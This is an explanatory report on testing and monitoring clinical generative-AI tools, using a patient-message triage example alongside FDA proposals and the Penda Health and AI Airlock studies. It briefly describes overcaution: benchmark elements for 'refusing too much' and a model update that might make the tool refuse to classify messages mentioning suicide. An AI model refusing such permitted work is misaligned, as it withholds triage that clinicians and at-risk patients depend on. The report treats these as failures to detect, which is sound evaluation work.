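In this illustration, handing staff the tenth of messages on which the tool is least confident catches 1.2 urgent messages a month that the tool missed. Having staff read a random tenth takes about the same time and catches 0.2. The benefit shrinks as staff take more messages, because the tool was confident about the remaining misses. Increasing staff time from 17 to 33 hours catches only 0.3 more a month.

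### Setting the limit with conformal prediction

A clinic still has to decide how low the confidence must be before the tool hands over a message. Split conformal prediction is a method for setting that limit from past cases. With 99 calibration cases and a 5% error target, it works as follows:

1. Nurses label 99 randomly chosen messages that nobody has used to train or adjust the tool.
2. For each message, testers subtract the probability the tool gave to the correct label from 1. If the tool gave the correct label 90%, the message's score is 0.10. A high score means the tool did badly.
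3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and calculate (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95. The threshold is the 95th smallest score.
4. For a new message, the software calculates the score each label would have if it were correct, and keeps every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.
5. If one label remains, the tool uses it. Otherwise it hands the message to a person.

Suppose the threshold is 0.80, so the software keeps any label with a probability of at least 20%. If a message gets 70% for "urgent" and 30% for "routine", both labels remain and a nurse reads the message. If "routine" gets 97%, only that label remains.

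The remaining labels include the correct one at least 95% of the time. If the new message comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 scores are ranked together, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This works even if the tool's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor tool will hand over more messages.

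The 5% limit applies to all messages, not just those the tool answers. If the tool hands over half of the messages and all the errors are in the half it answers, up to 10% of its answers could be wrong.

The guarantee is also an average over all messages, which is a serious weakness when urgent ones are rare. If the remaining labels included the correct one for 97% of routine messages and for none of the urgent ones, the overall figure could still be about 95%. The tool could then leave every urgent message unmarked and still meet the guarantee.

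The clinic can avoid this by calculating a separate threshold for urgent messages from 99 examples. Nurses would have to read about 4,950 random messages to find that many. With a 1% target, the threshold would be the highest of the 99 scores, because 100 × 0.99 = 99. The chance of wrongly ruling out "urgent" would then average no more than 1% across many clinics that did the same. A single clinic's rate could be higher, depending on its examples. By the rule of three, the clinic could be 95% confident only that its rate was no higher than about 3%.

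Conformal prediction also needs new cases to resemble those used to calibrate it. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested the method on prostate biopsies in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. On new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanner, the system made one error in 794 cancer diagnoses, compared with 14 without the method, and flagged 22% of its predictions as unreliable. On unusual types of prostate tissue, it flagged 80%, so pathologists would have had to diagnose most of those cases themselves.

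Olsson and colleagues also found that the method could detect a change of laboratory or scanner from a few dozen cases or fewer. Clinics can use it as a warning, but they have to label new calibration cases before the guarantee holds again. The message tool would need recalibration after a model update or if patients began writing about a new virus.

### Disagreement between runs

A tool that writes free text doesn't give a simple probability for its whole answer, so testers can run it several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed one such measure, semantic entropy, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

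The method groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they disagree. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. Testers then calculate the entropy as before, using each group's share of the answers in place of the token probabilities. Suppose a chatbot answers a patient's question ten times, and six answers tell her to go to hospital, three to see a doctor that day and one to rest at home. The entropy is about 1.3, regardless of how the answers are worded. If all ten gave the same advice, it would be zero.

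Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including biomedical questions. They measured the probability that a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one, which would be 0.50 for a measure no better than chance. It averaged 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. Penny-Dimri and colleagues (2025) later reported 0.76 for semantic entropy on obstetrics and gynaecology exam questions, and 0.62 for a simpler measure based on token probabilities.

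The signal can detect only errors that vary between runs. Tool B from the earlier comparison always makes the same mistakes, so its entropy would be zero on every one. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors and said it would not catch errors a model makes consistently, for example because its training data were wrong.

Consistent errors are common enough to matter in medicine. In Wind and colleagues' radiology test, 8.0% of answers without supporting text were both highly consistent and potentially harmful. A tool that handed cases to a clinician only when its runs disagreed would not have handed over those answers. Running each message ten times requires about ten times as much computing, though a clinic could do this only for the kinds of message where errors are most dangerous.

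### Learning when to use the clinician

The methods so far account only for how likely the AI is to be wrong, but a handover helps only if the person who receives the case is more likely to be right. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) introduces CoDoC, which accounts for how likely the AI and the clinician each are to be right.

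CoDoC learns from past cases that include the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis. For each range of scores, it estimates whether the AI or the clinician did better, then sends new cases in that range to whichever did. Suppose the message tool's labels are right 65% of the time, and nurses' labels 90%, on messages the tool gives a 30% to 70% chance of being urgent. Those messages should go to nurses. If the tool does as well as nurses on messages it gives less than a 1% chance of being urgent, it can label those itself.

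On past mammograms from British screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual process of two readers and an arbitrator, without missing more cancers. It would have cut clinicians' workload by about two thirds. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems, again without missing more cases.

These results all come from old cases in which clinicians had read every scan. If clinicians received only the difficult scans, they might read more carefully or tire sooner, and the estimates of whether the clinician or the AI does better would no longer be accurate. CoDoC also uses only the AI's score, not the scan, so if the AI gives a dangerous case the same score as thousands of easy ones, CoDoC will handle it the same way.

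*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler form of routing in German breast screening. Software labelled some scans as normal, but radiologists could still read them. If a radiologist judged a scan normal and the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of 3,959 alerts, and 204 women whose scans had triggered an alert were diagnosed with breast cancer. The alert came after the radiologist's reading, so it could not have influenced that first judgement.

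## Testing with real cases and real users before release

A tool can do well on stored messages, and nurses can catch most of its errors in a simulation, but the tool and the nurses may still work badly together when real patients write in on a busy day. The FDA's discussion paper suggests a sequence of tests that could find such problems before a product goes on sale. The agency calls this a competency-based approach because it borrows from the way medicine examines and supervises clinicians.

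Testing before release has two stages. In benchmarking, testers run the product through large sets of prepared cases outside the clinic. In clinical confirmation, they try it on real patients' cases or with people who use it as they would in practice. Crowell & Moring likens the first stage to board exams and the second to supervised practice.

Both stages test the finished product because testing the foundation model alone would miss faults elsewhere in the system. For example, the message tool's foundation model might recognise chest pain almost every time, but the clinic's portal might cut messages off at 500 characters. If a patient wrote four sentences about her repeat prescription before mentioning her chest pain, the tool would then label her message "routine".

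Lenz points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. Verification shows that a product meets its specification, and validation shows that it meets users' needs. She doubts whether the new names will make things clearer, and suggests that the types of testing and the acceptable sources of data may matter more.

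### The ten benchmark elements

Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA might ask makers to test, in four groups.

| Group | Element | Examples of what testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Slow escalation as a case develops, false reassurance, needless escalation |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Giving in to trick prompts, drifting during long conversations, refusing too much |
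| Safety | Knowing its limits | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Errors on current guidelines, drug interactions or special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Wrong doses for a patient's weight or kidney function, wrong units |
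| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Language that is hard to understand, cold or coercive |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Different answers on repeated runs, or after rewording or reordering |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Worse results for some dialects, accents or literacy levels |
| Agentic conduct | Acting safely | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without human approval |

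Makers would choose elements to suit the product's purpose and risk. The agentic element would matter little for a tool that only sorts the message queue, but a great deal for one that closes messages.

Testers could check whether the message tool recognises emergencies by writing cases that develop over several messages. For example, a patient might write at nine that she feels tired, at eleven that her arm aches and at noon that her jaw hurts. A tool that processes each message separately might label all three "routine". Testers would record how many messages the tool needs before it marks the case as an emergency. They would also add harmless messages with alarming words, such as "my heart sank when I saw the bill", to count false alarms.

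A test of whether the tool flags unclear messages would include some that nobody could classify from the text alone, such as "It's the same problem I told the nurse about yesterday." The correct label is "cannot classify", and a confident label of "routine" is an error even if the problem turns out to be minor.

To check consistency, testers could take 100 urgent messages and rewrite each one in four ways, for example with spelling mistakes or with the main symptom at the end. If the tool marks 98 of the originals as urgent but only 80 in all five versions, it could have missed any of the other 18 if the patient had worded the message differently.

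Makers shouldn't average the results, because an average can hide a poor score on one safety element. A tool that scores 99% on nine elements and 50% on recognising emergencies averages about 94%. Testers should set a separate pass mark for each element in advance. The FDA also wants graders who are independent of both the product's maker and the foundation model's developer, and would expect the same independence if the grader is a language model.

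Innolitics believes the FDA is open to shared benchmarks, which would make products easier to compare by giving them all the same test instead of one written by each maker. But the agency also recognises that public tests can leak into training data, may not represent real patients, and can become saturated, meaning that most products score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. At the FDA's advisory committee meeting in November 2024, agency scientist Aldo Badano warned that models can become too closely fitted to standard datasets. An independent body could keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, but if its writers overlooked a kind of case, no product would be tested on it.

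### What exam scores failed to predict

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that do well on medical questions also help ordinary people. In late 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

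The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a health website. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models, which are now old.

The models did better alone than participants did when using them. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and participants using them in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without an assigned model chose the right action about as often as those with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

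Information was lost at two points. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because participants left out details. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and participants added symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

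Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Two cheaper tests did not predict these failures. The researchers first scored the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it gave the right answer. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did not do well on the same scenarios as real people. Their results also varied much less than people's did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or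 all chose the wrong one.

The comparison between models and people is somewhat unfair, because the models were given a complete, well-organised description that no patient would write. Participants also weren't ill, and fear or pain might change what people say and whether they follow advice. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether higher exam scores would mean better results for users. The experiment is strong evidence against releasing a patient-facing tool on the basis of exam scores alone, but weaker evidence about how well current models would help real patients.

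### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA describes five ways to confirm that a product works in practice, and Innolitics ranks them from least to most rigorous. The FDA doesn't expect every product to need the most rigorous one.

Retrospective evaluation uses stored cases from real patients. It can reveal problems that prepared questions don't, because real messages contain misspellings, forwarded emails and several complaints at once. Where real cases are scarce, the FDA might let makers add synthetic ones. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes difficulties with synthetic data. The agency and Philips Healthcare examined 4,000 radiology reports written by a language model. They also used a language model to judge such output, but were concerned that it might reinforce errors and biases instead of checking for them independently. British device regulations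 don't specify whether or how makers can use synthetic data as evidence.

In a shadow deployment, the product runs on live cases, but its outputs are not used in patient care. This can reveal faults in timing and connections that tests on stored cases can't. If the clinic's portal passed messages to the tool only once an hour, for example, the labels would be as accurate as in the retrospective test, but some would arrive after the patient should have left for hospital.

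The MHRA tried a form of pre-release testing in the first phase of AI Airlock, which ran from May 2024 to March 2025. Four of 40 applicants completed the programme. Some testing took place in workshops and some, such as AutoMedica's tests of SmartGuideline, in virtual settings. In the real-world setting, products ran alongside doctors on anonymised patient data, and nobody used the outputs to make decisions about patients.

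One of the four projects used a monitoring dashboard called FAMOS, from the company Newton's Tree. It covered 180 reports at two hospitals, and at one of them the team found that clinicians tended to rely too much on the AI. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and level of experience all contributed. A shadow deployment that hid the AI's output from clinicians entirely would have missed this, because they can't rely too much on output they never see.

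Trained actors who play patients can show how a tool handles a conversation, including what it fails to ask. They can also reveal errors that tests on stored messages miss. Suppose 20 of the clinic's 200 urgent patients a month leave out the symptom that makes their case urgent. Nurses who label the stored messages see the same incomplete text, so they call those messages routine and count the tool's "routine" label as correct. If an actor plays a patient having a heart attack, testers already know the case is urgent, so they would discover that the tool never received any information about the chest pain. The clinic could then add a question about chest pain to the portal.

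Researchers at Google used actors to test AMIE, a language model system for diagnostic conversations. The actors chatted by text with AMIE and with primary care doctors. Specialists who reviewed the chats rated AMIE higher on most measures. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they don't normally see patients by text chat. Actors also describe scripted symptoms more clearly than many patients would, and they don't have to decide whether to follow the advice.

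In clinician adjudication, clinicians review the product's outputs on real patients' cases, which are messier than an actor's script, and judge whether the outputs are acceptable. This suits tools that can give more than one right answer. Ideally, the clinicians don't know which outputs came from the product. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of this kind at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's own quality team rated 100 randomly chosen responses from an early version of a tool called AI Consult and found none unsafe, though one case had too little documentation to judge. By the rule of three, with no unsafe responses among the other 99, the true unsafe rate could still be as high as about 3%.

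The audit also found many cases in which clinicians had ignored correct and useful advice. Adjudicators can judge whether advice is good, but only a prospective study, which follows new patients as clinicians use the product, can show whether it improves care. In the most rigorous version, researchers randomly decide who gets the product.

The five forms don't follow a strict sequence. Testing with actors exposes no patients to risk, yet it comes after shadow deployment, which uses live cases. A chatbot maker might sensibly begin with actors, because stored records contain no conversations with the chatbot. Covington's objection to the risk grid applies here too, because makers can't yet tell which of the five forms they would need.

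### The Penda Health trial

The later version of AI Consult runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red alert that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician makes every decision. Penda used GPT-4o, partly because it responded quickly.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues analysed nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

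| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

Live use exposed problems that earlier testing had not. When many clinicians used the tool at once, it responded too slowly to be useful, and engineers had to rework the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians wrote up visits only after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the alerts came too late.

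Penda also ran the tool in shadow mode for the clinicians without access, recording the alerts they would have seen. After a month, clinicians with the tool were leaving red alerts unresolved only slightly less often than those who couldn't see the alerts. Penda responded with coaching, local champions and private feedback that ranked clinicians against their peers. The tool's effect then grew.

The fall in errors reflects both the tool and the coaching, so a clinic that bought the software without the coaching might see a smaller benefit. Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side and could have learned from each other, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was.

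A more serious limitation is that the physicians rated only the patients' records. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, so some of the gain may be better note-keeping. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered. If their answers are independent, the true rate in the AI group could plausibly be anywhere from about one percentage point lower than in the other group to slightly higher.

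Penda's safety reports included no cases where the tool's advice actively caused harm. But staff would have been much less likely to report a green tick that wrongly reassured a clinician, because nothing would have drawn their attention to it.

OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physician raters, which is a reason to repeat it independently. Ratings by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The two models may be biased towards the same kinds of record, so the physicians' figure is safer to use.

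### Compared with whom?

Testers also have to decide what performance to compare the product with. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possibilities from the FDA's discussion paper: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the accepted standard of care, or a median clinician in practice. The FDA leaves open whether the clinicians should be generalists or specialists.

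A panel sets a high standard, because several experts with time to confer will usually do better than the one tired clinician a patient sees. But if the panel's consensus defines the right answers, a product can at best match the panel.

Comparing a tool with the median clinician can mislead, even though it sounds more realistic, because the median can hide large differences between clinicians. Suppose five nurses share a clinic's messages equally and catch 99%, 98%, 97%, 90% and 70% of the urgent ones. The median is 97%, but together they catch only 90.8%, or about 182 of the 200 urgent messages a month. A tool that catches 94% would do worse than the median nurse, but it would catch 188. At another clinic, where the nurses catch 99%, 99%, 90%, 90% and 90%, a tool that catches 92% would beat the median and still miss about three more urgent messages a month than the nurses do.

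For a clinic deciding whether to adopt a tool, the most useful comparison is usually with the care its patients would otherwise get. Bean and colleagues did this by letting the control group search the internet. Comparing the language models only with no help could have made them look useful when they were no better than what people already had. A comparison with existing care can also be very easy to pass. A chatbot that does better than a three-month wait for an appointment may still give poor advice, and the result no longer applies if the clinic hires another nurse and the wait shortens.

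The comparison also has to match how people will use the product. Penda rightly compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't, because the tool never acts alone. Whatever the comparison, testers need to agree beforehand how much worse than the alternative a result can be and still count as equally good.

### How far the licensing comparison holds

The FDA drew on several proposals for regulating clinical AI more like human clinicians. Innolitics names a 2025 paper by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and a 2026 paper by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to the FDA's summary, quoted by Eglovitch, two recent studies concluded that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules. The studies proposed licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic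 re-evaluation and public reporting instead.

Comparing clinical AI to doctors is reasonable, because doctors are unpredictable too and examiners test them on a small sample of the cases they will meet. Patients rely on doctors because the exam is backed by years of training, supervision and limits on what each specialty may do.

But a licence doesn't guarantee a low error rate. In Kenya, most primary care comes from clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year in a supervised internship. The Penda figures imply that physicians found diagnostic errors in roughly a third of the visits without AI Consult, and treatment errors in more than half. An AI system can therefore be as competent as a licensed clinician and still make many errors.

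Exam results are also weaker evidence of practical skill in a model than in a person. A student who can answer questions on bleeding around the brain has usually also learned to ask about the headache, notice that the patient is confused and insist on an ambulance. Examiners can partly assume these skills or check them during training. The models in Bean and colleagues' experiment had the knowledge but did not reliably draw out the facts or get the advice across. At the 2024 committee meeting, the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar also pointed to the gap between medical exams and real conversations with patients. This objection is strongest against relying on benchmarks alone, and it supports the supervised practice that the licensing proposals include.

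A second difference is how errors spread. Suppose examiners wrongly pass one candidate in 100. Among 500 new doctors, about five will be unfit, and they will treat about 1% of the patients. If the examiners assess one model for use at 500 clinics, there is a 1% chance that every patient gets an unfit model. The expected number of patients affected is the same, but an unfit model would affect all the clinics at once, and none could notice the problem by comparing its tool with a neighbour's. Regulators therefore have good reason to set a higher pass mark for a model than for a doctor. However, a model's maker can correct a known fault at every clinic at once, whereas each doctor has to learn separately.

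Testers can also ask a model far more questions than they could ask a student, who would tire after a few hundred. They can give a model 100,000 questions and repeat any of them, as long as they can mark the answers, so there is no reason to limit testing to an amount that suits a person.

Accountability is harder to transfer. A doctor who ignores a dangerous symptom can lose her licence or face a lawsuit, which gives her a reason to be careful. A model faces neither penalty, so a licence for one would have to name the company or hospital that is responsible for its mistakes. The FDA has asked what responsibilities health systems and vendors should have, but Digital Health Insights finds it unclear how a standard based on the average clinician would fit with liability for harm.

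Supervised practice works for doctors partly because the person who finishes it is the one who goes on to treat patients. Supervisors can watch a trainee less closely once they know the trainee's weaknesses. If a supplier replaces the model behind a clinic's tool after the tool's supervised period ends, the clinic can't assume the new model has the same weaknesses.

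## Monitoring in use and after model changes

If the clinic tests its message tool in March, the result applies to the patients, staff and software it had then. Drift is a change in performance over time, caused by new patients, new practices or changes to the model.

A clinical AI tool can become less useful even if its software stays the same. The FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024), a record of the advisory committee's first meeting, describes a tool at UC San Diego Health that looked for signs of COVID-19 on chest X-rays. At first it influenced clinical decisions in 20% of cases. As other tests for the virus improved, the tool became less relevant, and the hospital stopped using it in 2020.

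Model updates can cause more sudden changes. Hall Render notes that a foundation model can affect what a product refuses to answer and how it formats its output. After an update, the message tool might start refusing to classify messages that mention suicide. It might also answer "Urgent: chest pain" instead of "urgent", and the clinic's portal might not recognise the new format.

Participants in the second phase of AI Airlock warned that users may check outputs less carefully as they come to trust a product, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). They suggested tracking how long staff spend on each review and how much they edit. These are indirect signs of how carefully staff check, since a quick review may mean that the output was good.

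### What each monitoring method detects

The FDA's discussion paper mentions three kinds of monitoring: repeated benchmarking, clinician review of a sample of outputs, and checks for declining performance. Clinics also learn about errors from incident reports.

| Method | What it can detect | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a fixed test set | Changes to the model, prompts or other software | Within a day, if run daily | Changes in patients or practice |
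| Clinician review of sampled outputs | Wrong outputs on current cases | Months, if errors are rare | Errors outside the sample, or that reviewers don't recognise |
| Drift statistics | Unusual changes in inputs or outputs | Days or weeks | Errors that barely affect the totals |
| Incident reports | Harm that someone connects to the tool | Often months | Errors nobody notices or reports |

A fixed test set is the quickest way to detect a bad update. If the clinic reruns the tool on 300 stored urgent messages, a tool with a 1% miss rate should miss about three, while one with a 5% miss rate should miss about 15. But if the messages were collected before a new virus appeared, the test can't measure how well the tool handles patients who have it.

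Clinician review covers current cases and works well when errors are fairly common. At the FDA meeting, Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners described a review of 3,000 radiology reports by a panel of radiologists. The AI-generated impression (the summary of findings) contained a clinically significant error in 4.8% of the reports, or about 144, which is enough to estimate the rate fairly precisely.

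Dale Webster of Google told the committee that large-scale monitoring of generative AI is slow and costly because people have to judge its outputs. Automated scores can help, but the MHRA found that they can't replace clinicians' judgement. It based this finding partly on Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that drafts hospital discharge summaries.

The clinic can compute drift statistics without deciding which outputs are correct. To monitor inputs, it could track the length of messages or the share that mention a fever. Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes a similar check for individual patients, in which software would warn the doctor if a scan differed greatly from those used to train and test the AI.

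To monitor outputs, the clinic could count the messages the tool marks as urgent. Suppose it normally marks about 300 a month, including around 100 false alarms. If an update halved the total, staff would notice within days. But if the share of urgent messages it missed rose from 1% to 5%, the tool would mark only eight fewer messages a month, and random variation often moves the total by 15 or more.

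Incident reports can reveal problems nobody thought to measure, but they usually arrive after a patient has been harmed. At a 5% miss rate, the tool misses ten urgent messages a month, and on the earlier assumption the delay harms one of those ten patients. If one in five such injuries leads to a report that names the tool, the first report will arrive after five months on average. Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, told the committee that patients also need a structured way to report AI errors.

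### How long a rise in misses can go unnoticed

Suppose nurses review 500 random messages a month, of which about ten are urgent. If the tool's miss rate rises from 1% to 5%, the chance that they see at least one miss that month is

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 40%

They would therefore usually see nothing wrong in the first month. A single miss would be weak evidence of a change, because they would see at least one in about 10% of months even at the old rate. Waiting for two misses in the same month would avoid most false alarms, but detecting the rise would then take almost a year on average.

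A sequential test combines evidence from one month to the next. One example is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It gives each result points according to how much more likely that result is at the bad rate than at the acceptable one. A miss is five times as likely at 5% as at 1%, so it scores ln 5, or 1.61. A catch is slightly less likely, so it scores ln(0.95/0.99), or −0.041. Dividing both by 0.041 gives a test that staff can run by hand:

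1. Start at zero.
2. Add 39 points for each urgent message in the sample that the tool missed.
3. Subtract one point for each urgent message it caught, but never go below zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total reaches 60.

The alarm goes off when the tool misses two urgent messages and catches no more than 18 between those misses. At a 5% miss rate, this takes about 50 urgent messages on average, or five months at this clinic. At a 1% miss rate, false alarms occur about once every five years. A lower threshold would detect a rise in the miss rate sooner but cause more false alarms.

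Five months is still a long time. In that period, the tool would miss about 50 urgent messages instead of ten, and the extra delays would harm about four patients.

The clinic can find misses sooner by reviewing the messages most likely to contain them. In the handover example, the 1,000 messages on which the tool was least confident contained 60% of its misses. If nurses review half of those 1,000 messages instead of 500 random ones, they see 30% of all misses instead of 5%. They would then find an average of three misses a month after the rise, compared with 0.6 before it. An alarm triggered by three or more misses in a month would detect the rise in less than two months on average and give a false alarm about once every three and a half years.

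Targeting uncertain outputs for review works only if the tool's errors still tend to be among them, and an update could change that. The clinic should therefore choose part of the sample at random. It also can't estimate the overall miss rate from the targeted sample alone.

Changes in small groups take even longer to detect. If one in ten urgent messages comes from a patient writing in a second language, the random sample contains about one such message a month, and the same CUSUM would take about four years to detect a rise in that group alone.

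### The MHRA's second-phase findings

The second phase of AI Airlock ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and covered seven products. The clearest evidence for monitoring came from TORTUS, the note-drafting software. The company tested two safeguards in a virtual setting and then in a shadow run under real conditions. The one that removes invented content worked in both. The other, designed to stop users from manipulating the model, greatly reduced out-of-scope output in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in the shadow run, because users there weren't trying to manipulate the model.

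The company detected possible out-of-scope output in about 39% of real notes when no safeguards were active, and in 20% when they were. The safeguard against invented content probably accounts for most of the fall, since the other safeguard made little difference in real use. One note in five is still a lot, although the figures don't show how many of these notes could have affected a patient's care.

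The MHRA also found that monitoring thresholds should depend on clinical importance as well as statistics. Suppose 100 clinics use the message tool, and the share of routine messages it wrongly marks rises from 1% to 1.1%. With about a million messages a month across all the clinics, the change would be statistically unmistakable, but nurses at each clinic would open only about ten more messages a month. A rise in the miss rate from 1% to 5% at a single clinic is far more dangerous but could take months to detect.

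Clinically important changes are harder to define when the right answer is uncertain. Eye2Gene, which helps detect genetic eye diseases, has few patients to learn from, and genetic tests often don't settle the diagnosis. Another problem, raised by DeepX AI, which sorts skin lesions, is that good overall results can hide poor performance on some skin tones.

Britain's monitoring rules generally assume that changes in performance are distinct and detectable, and that incidents will prompt regulators to act. The MHRA acknowledges that some AI systems may change continuously and in ways that are hard to detect. Its report doesn't settle what makers should monitor or how often. The evidence is also limited because it comes from a few products, and the companies carried out their own case studies.

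### Agreeing on changes in advance

Monitoring is useful only if someone can fix the problems it finds. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker and the regulator agree in advance which changes the maker may make and how it will test each one. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission. Such a plan might allow the message tool's maker to revise the tool's prompt if the new version misses no more than three of 300 urgent messages and none about chest pain.

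Safe Summarisation's plan covers changes to prompts, reference data, the foundation model and the monitoring itself. Each type of change has its own triggers, evidence requirements and human approval. The plan uses the same measures as routine monitoring, such as how often summaries contain invented content, and blocks a change that fails its checks.

The size of a technical change is a poor guide to its risk. DeepX AI explored phasing out the step in which a clinician confirms its results, which might make the model's errors more dangerous even if the model stays the same. Replacing a foundation model could be a minor or a major change for Safe Summarisation, depending partly on whether the new model comes from the same family.

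Lenz points out that American quality rules require verification after release when a maker changes a device's design, but performance may drift without any such change. A change control plan can't cover this drift, so it needs to work alongside continuous monitoring.

Legal support for these plans varies. The FDA already accepts them, and UpDoc's clearance included one. Draft British regulations published in 2026 would introduce them formally, but not for the lowest-risk class of devices or for general laboratory tests. In the US, Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. The draft bill is open for comment until 1 December.

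### When the supplier changes the model

A maker that builds on another company's foundation model can ask to use one fixed version, a practice called version pinning. Pinning prevents unannounced upgrades, but it keeps the version's known faults, and the supplier may eventually withdraw that version. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) advises investors to check whether a supplier can discontinue a model or restrict its use in health care, and whether the medtech company has a fallback.

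The maker also needs enough notice of a model change to retest. If testing takes six weeks and the contract guarantees two weeks' notice, the maker may have to choose between an untested model and no service.

The FDA is considering a voluntary system in which foundation model developers would give it confidential files about their models. Innolitics says the files could include commitments about updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that product makers could refer to the files in their own applications but would still have to show that their products are safe and effective. Because the system would be voluntary, a developer that didn't want to promise notice of updates could stay out.

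A clinic can look for unannounced updates by rerunning stored messages every morning and comparing each label with the previous day's. It first needs to know how many labels normally change by chance. If usually no more than two in 300 change, and one morning 15 do, the system has probably changed. The clinic could then have staff read every message, as they did before it bought the tool, until the supplier explains the change and the new version passes the full set of tests.

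The clinic also needs to check which messages the new version misses, because missed messages about chest pain do more harm than the same number about infected wounds.

### What recalls can and can't show

A study described by Paragon Health Institute found that 6.3% of roughly 900 AI devices had been recalled after the FDA allowed them on the market. Devices without clinical validation had more recalls per device. Another study, of 903 devices, found that clinical performance studies had been reported for only about half when they were authorised. The makers of a quarter of the devices had explicitly stated that there were no such studies.

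The link between recalls and missing validation is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that missing validation caused the recalls. Unvalidated devices may differ from validated ones in age, type or maker. They may also be more widely used, which would give people more chances to find faults.

The 6.3% figure also doesn't measure how often AI harms patients. In the US, a recall can be a correction, such as a software update, as well as a removal from the market. A device that misses cancers may never be recalled if nobody traces them back to it, and a maker that monitors its product carefully may issue more recalls because it finds more faults.

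Adverse event reports have similar limits. The FDA's public database contains reports of injuries and malfunctions, but it doesn't record how often people used each device, so nobody can calculate an injury rate from it. The reports are also of little use for assessing generative AI, because few if any authorised devices use it.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. For example, it might allow the message tool onto the market after it handles 60 urgent messages without a miss, instead of 300. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the miss rate would then be 5% instead of 1%.

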